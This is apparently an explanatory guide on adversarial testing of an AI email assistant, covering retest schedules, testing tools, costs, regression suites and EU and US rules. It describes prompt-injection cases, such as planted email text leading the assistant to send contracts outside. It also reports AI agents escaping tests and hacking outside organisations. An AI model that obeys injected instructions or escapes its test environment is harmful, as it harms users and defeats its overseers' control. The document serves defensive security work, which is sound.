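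Defences built around a model can interfere much more with ordinary work. *AutoPI* took injections that had beaten an unprotected agent and replayed them against three such defences (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE). Only 3% to 8% worked again, but the defences also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points. That loss might be acceptable for an agent that handles payments, but it could lead employees to stop using the email assistant. The attacks were also not adapted to the defences, so the real security gain is probably smaller than these results suggest.

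When the team reruns legitimate requests after a repair, it should count how many tasks the assistant finishes, because counting refusals would miss tasks the assistant leaves unfinished without saying so.

A repair can also move the failure somewhere else. *AutoPI* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes how Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A test that covered only tool results would have shown an improvement. Similarly, the classifier that diverted requests away from Fable 5.1 in a coding test moved the weakness to the older model that received them.

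If the company stops the email assistant from sending contracts to outside addresses, testers should check every other way a contract could reach outsiders, including calendar invitations and shared folders. They should also repeat the attack on other products that use the same model or mail connector, since a repair to one product may not protect the others.

If the repair is a fixed rule, the team can close the finding once it has looked for exceptions and found none. Training and detectors usually leave some chance that the attack will succeed, and marking the finding "fixed" would hide that. The record should give the remaining success rate, the attacker used to measure it, and the number of attempts. It should also name the manager who accepted the risk, so that someone is responsible for reconsidering the decision if the assistant later gains access to more valuable files.

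## When to test again, and what the rules require

The remaining attack success rate in a repair record describes the email assistant only on the day of the test. The company needs to decide in advance what would make that rate out of date and who has to measure it again.

### Who tests at each stage

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides a system's life into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* uses four phases and lists red teaming in all of them. The table gives release and incidents their own rows, because each needs different tests.

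| Stage | Model's developer | Application's builder | Organisation using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Chooses which harms to train against and when to evaluate | Writes the threat model and limits what the product can reach | Lists the data and accounts it would connect |
| Before release | Attacks the model and passes on the findings | Attacks the whole product | Tests the product with its own roles, files and settings |
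| At release | Identifies the exact version on offer | Checks that the live settings match the tested ones | Tells staff about known weaknesses |
| In use | Tests each new version and gives notice of it | Reruns stored tests after changes and looks for new attacks | Reads the logs and tests its own changes |
| After an incident | Finds out which versions of the model are affected | Reproduces the attack and tests the repair | Keeps the logs and checks what the attacker could have reached |
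| Retirement | Gives customers time to test a replacement | Deletes indexes, memories and passwords | Checks that the old connections no longer work |

An organisation can have more than one of these roles. ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts an AI system as a developer, and anyone who deploys one in their own infrastructure as a system operator. The company that built its email assistant on a rented model is both. A law firm that bought the finished assistant would probably be only an operator, judging by the examples in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the ETSI standard closely follows.

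The law firm would still have to test, because ETSI requires operators to do so before deployment, with the developer's support. Only the firm knows which of its lawyers may see which client's files. Ofcom notes that application builders often run their own red teams regardless of what testing the model's developer has done. It considers this particularly important when the developer doesn't share its full results.

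Under the ETSI standard, developers must tell operators about security threats they can't resolve, and operators must tell users. The seller should therefore tell the firm that a prompt injection in a stranger's email might mislead the assistant, and the firm should tell its lawyers.

Testing is easy to neglect when a system is retired. ETSI requires secure deletion of the relevant data and configuration details, but does not mention a test afterwards. An assistant that nobody uses may still have permission to read every mailbox, so someone should try its old credentials after the shutdown to confirm that they no longer work. RAND lists decommissioning under both design and operation, which makes sense because the people who set up a connection know best what will need removing. When a developer retires a model, every product that still uses it needs a replacement model and a new test.

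### After a change, on a calendar or after an event

Most teams need to retest when the system changes, at set intervals, and after unscheduled events such as an incident or a newly published attack.

It makes sense to run regression tests after each change. If the assistant ignored the instructions in a stored email yesterday but follows them after today's edit, the edit is the likely cause and the programmer can undo it. A new model or tool justifies a week of expert testing, but a small edit rarely does.

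It can be hard to decide which changes are big enough to require a new test. ETSI recommends new security testing after "major" updates, and Microsoft suggests extra tests after "significant" ones, but a programmer in a hurry to release a change has a reason to call it minor. The company could instead adopt a written rule requiring a full test after any change to which model it uses, what the assistant can do, or who can supply text that the assistant reads. It should also limit the number of small edits between full tests, since several changes that look harmless can cause a problem together, as they did in GPT-4o.

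Testing on a schedule catches problems that testing only after known changes would miss, because the provider may alter a model without telling anyone and attackers improve even if the product stays the same. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests starting with a test every three months for high-risk agents and every six months for others. Agents that change often should also be tested more often. Each round should include the attacks used at deployment and any developed since.

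Microsoft gives no evidence that three months is better than two or five, and it sells software that schedules these tests. Still, the figures are a usable starting point. If a new kind of attack appears at a random time, the next test is on average about six and a half weeks away for a team that tests quarterly, and about three months away for one that tests twice a year. New adaptive attacks suit this schedule because they are expensive and their value doesn't depend on any particular edit.

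Six weeks is too long to wait when criminals are already using an attack, so some events should trigger an immediate test of the reported attack and its variants. An attack on a competitor's assistant should also count as such an event if both assistants use the same model or connector.

Microsoft also recommends comparing each round of testing with earlier ones. If an agent passed every test at deployment but fails new ones after a model update, the update may not be the cause, because the old version was never tested against the new attacks and might have failed them too. Microsoft calls such a case a security regression, which could mislead. To find out whether it is one, the team has to run the new attacks on the old version, so it needs continued access to that version. ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned access and previews of new models, and customers should ask for both.

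### Tools that run the tests

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 tools, including four widely used open-source ones that do different jobs:

- **garak**, from NVIDIA, scans a model with a broad set of probes for jailbreaks, injections and leaks. It is a quick first check on a replacement model.
- **Promptfoo** tests applications and agents, and can run automatically whenever programmers submit a change. This makes it a good fit for regression tests.
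- **PyRIT**, from Microsoft, lets a security team script attacks that take several turns, so it is more useful for the periodic search for new attacks.
- **Inspect**, from UK AISI, is a general framework for evaluating models and agents. A team can use it to build repeatable tasks with its own scoring.

The comparison is based on the projects' own documentation, not laboratory tests, so it shows what each tool is for but not how many failures it would find. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, so a company using it to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's may want to read the test code, which is public.

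All four tools had new releases between September and November 2026. An update can change the attacks or the judge, so results can change even if the assistant hasn't. The team should record the tool's version with each result, and run the old and new versions on the same assistant before comparing figures.

### A year of tests for the email assistant

Suppose the company has five tests:

- a regression suite of 60 stored attacks, with ten runs each (600 runs)
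- 100 ordinary tasks, with two runs each (200 runs)
- a permission check covering 40 combinations of role and document type (40 runs)
- an automated attacker that starts afresh, with 100 attempts on each of 20 tasks (2,000 runs)
- two experts who attack the assistant for five days.

A full test uses all five. The table is based on a cost of $0.10 per run, or $0.25 with the automated attacker, and $1,000 a day for an expert. All the figures are illustrative.

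| Change or event | Tests it triggers | Times a year | Runs each time | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff edit the standing instructions | Regression suite and ordinary tasks | 24 | 800 | $80 |
| A supplier updates the attachment reader | Ordinary tasks, and a check of the reader's version and network access | 12 | 200 | $20 |
| The company connects a new shared folder | All four automated tests | 4 | 2,840 | $584 |
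| The assistant gains a tool, such as a calendar | Full test | 1 | 2,840 | $10,584 |
| The company replaces the model | Full test | 2 | 2,840 | $10,584 |
| A quarter passes without a full test | Full test | 1 | 2,840 | $10,584 |
| Someone reports a working attack | 50 variants with 20 runs each, then the regression suite and ordinary tasks, plus two expert days | 3 | 1,800 | $2,180 |

The year's testing takes 49,720 runs and costs $53,372, of which $46,000 pays for 46 days of expert time. Even if every run cost five times as much, the experts would still cost more than the runs. Testing all 24 edits to the instructions costs only $1,920, so skipping some of those tests would save the company very little.

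Only one full test has to be scheduled, because changes have triggered one in each of the other three quarters. A company whose assistant hardly changed would need four scheduled tests a year to keep to Microsoft's quarterly pace.

Expert time was a large expense in older exercises too. According to Ofcom, OpenAI had 50 outside specialists test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, reportedly at about $100 an hour, or $50,000 to $200,000 in total fees. The company's actual costs could be very different, especially if its agent takes dozens of steps per task.

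### Keeping the regression suite useful

A simple pass or fail works for regression tests of fixed rules, where a single exception is a bug.

This rule doesn't work for defences that only make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose each of the 60 stored attacks still succeeds 2% of the time. In ten runs, each has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, so about 11 of the 60 will raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. Staff who see 11 false alarms after every edit will soon ignore them. It is better to count successes across all the attacks. If nothing has changed, the team should expect about 12 successes in 600 runs, and would see 20 or more only about 2% of the time. It could investigate when the total reaches 20, and separately check any single attack that succeeds much more often than before.

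Test suites also become outdated, usually unnoticed because the results look good. For example, a stored attack email may refer the assistant to a folder that the company has since renamed. The attack now fails because the folder is missing, and the suite records a pass. The check for whether an attack succeeded can become outdated too. If it covers only the outbox, it will miss a contract sent out through the new calendar tool.

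Another cause is that people tune the product to the suite. If programmers rewrite the standing instructions until all 60 attacks fail, the instructions may stop those 60 but few others. If the attacks are public, the model's developer may also have trained the model on them. To check for this, the company can hide some attacks from the programmers and use them only in full tests. If the visible attacks almost always fail while the hidden ones often succeed, the suite no longer measures security in general.

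The team can find tests that no longer work by occasionally running the suite on a copy of the assistant with its defences switched off. An attack that fails even there needs repair or replacement. It may still be worth archiving, because it could work again when the company moves to another provider's model. Running the archive only when the model changes keeps the regular suite short.

Microsoft makes the security team responsible for adding new attacks to the collection and warns against rerunning the same set indefinitely. The team should also limit near-duplicates so that one trick doesn't dominate the total.

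### What EU law requires

Most official guidance on adversarial testing is voluntary for the company with the email assistant. The clearest legal duty is in the EU and applies to the developers of the most powerful models.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities or reach could cause serious harm on a large scale. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", but the article sets no interval for repeating the tests.

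The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the introduction that helps people interpret the Act, says providers should evaluate a model, particularly before they first put it on the market, through internal or independent testing. They should then assess and reduce the risks "continuously", for example through post-market monitoring, which means tracking how the model behaves after release. A provider could assess risks continuously in many ways, and the recital doesn't specify how many of them must involve attacking the model.

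The Act has separate rules on post-market monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't one, but it could become one if managers start using it to rank candidates. The company would then have new legal duties without changing any code, which is another reason to keep track of how people use the assistant. Data-protection law may also apply from the start, because the assistant reads personal mail.

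### The code of practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into a more detailed procedure. Developers can follow the code or show compliance another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under Article 55, according to a statement published by the Future of Life Institute.

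The code combines all three kinds of timing. Developers run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" they choose, which may depend on time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. They do a full risk assessment before release and whenever they have good reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, and better methods of evaluation. A serious incident or near miss is also a reason, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

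A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This is stricter than ETSI's advice on updates. But the developer decides whether a change has that effect, unless a regulator disagrees.

The closest thing to a fixed testing frequency is the requirement that developers who follow the code send the EU's AI Office an updated safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. The deadline applies only to the report, and a developer could meet it without new red teaming, because Samwald and colleagues list red teaming as one of several evaluation methods and let developers reuse earlier assessments that are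 still appropriate.

The provisions on outside testers may do more for repeated testing, because they let outsiders test when they choose rather than on the developer's schedule. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, developers give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

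A developer must report a serious incident soon after learning that its model was involved. The first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the cause and any safeguards that failed. To meet a five-day deadline, a developer needs to have logging and a way to reproduce failures in place before an incident happens.

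### The first enforcement cases

The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by investigating developers and fining them up to 3% of yearly sales.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had asked both companies for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

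On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either.

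The legal dispute is about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code gives some support to a broad reading of the Act, since it covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the Commission's view prevails, developers will have a legal reason as well as a practical one to contain their tests properly.

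### Voluntary standards and the US bills

ETSI's standard comes closest to covering a product like the email assistant. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but a company has to follow it only if a law or contract requires it. The standard requires ("shall") developers to test a system before release and operators to test it before deployment, but only recommends ("should") that developers test it again after a major update.

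Two other requirements partly close that gap. Developers and operators *shall* rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which would cover a replacement model. They *shall* also review the threats when they add or change a setting. The standard contains no firm commitment to retest after updates or at a fixed interval, so a customer who wants either needs to put it in the contract.

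In the US, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It calls for regular evaluation of safety risks and for monitoring after deployment, but sets no interval for the evaluations. In February 2026, CAISI, part of NIST, started an initiative on standards for AI agents. It aims to support industry-led standards, so it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to test.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI, none of them yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it would mainly affect the first test. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies,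 which could make it easier to test models repeatedly. Most of that act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.
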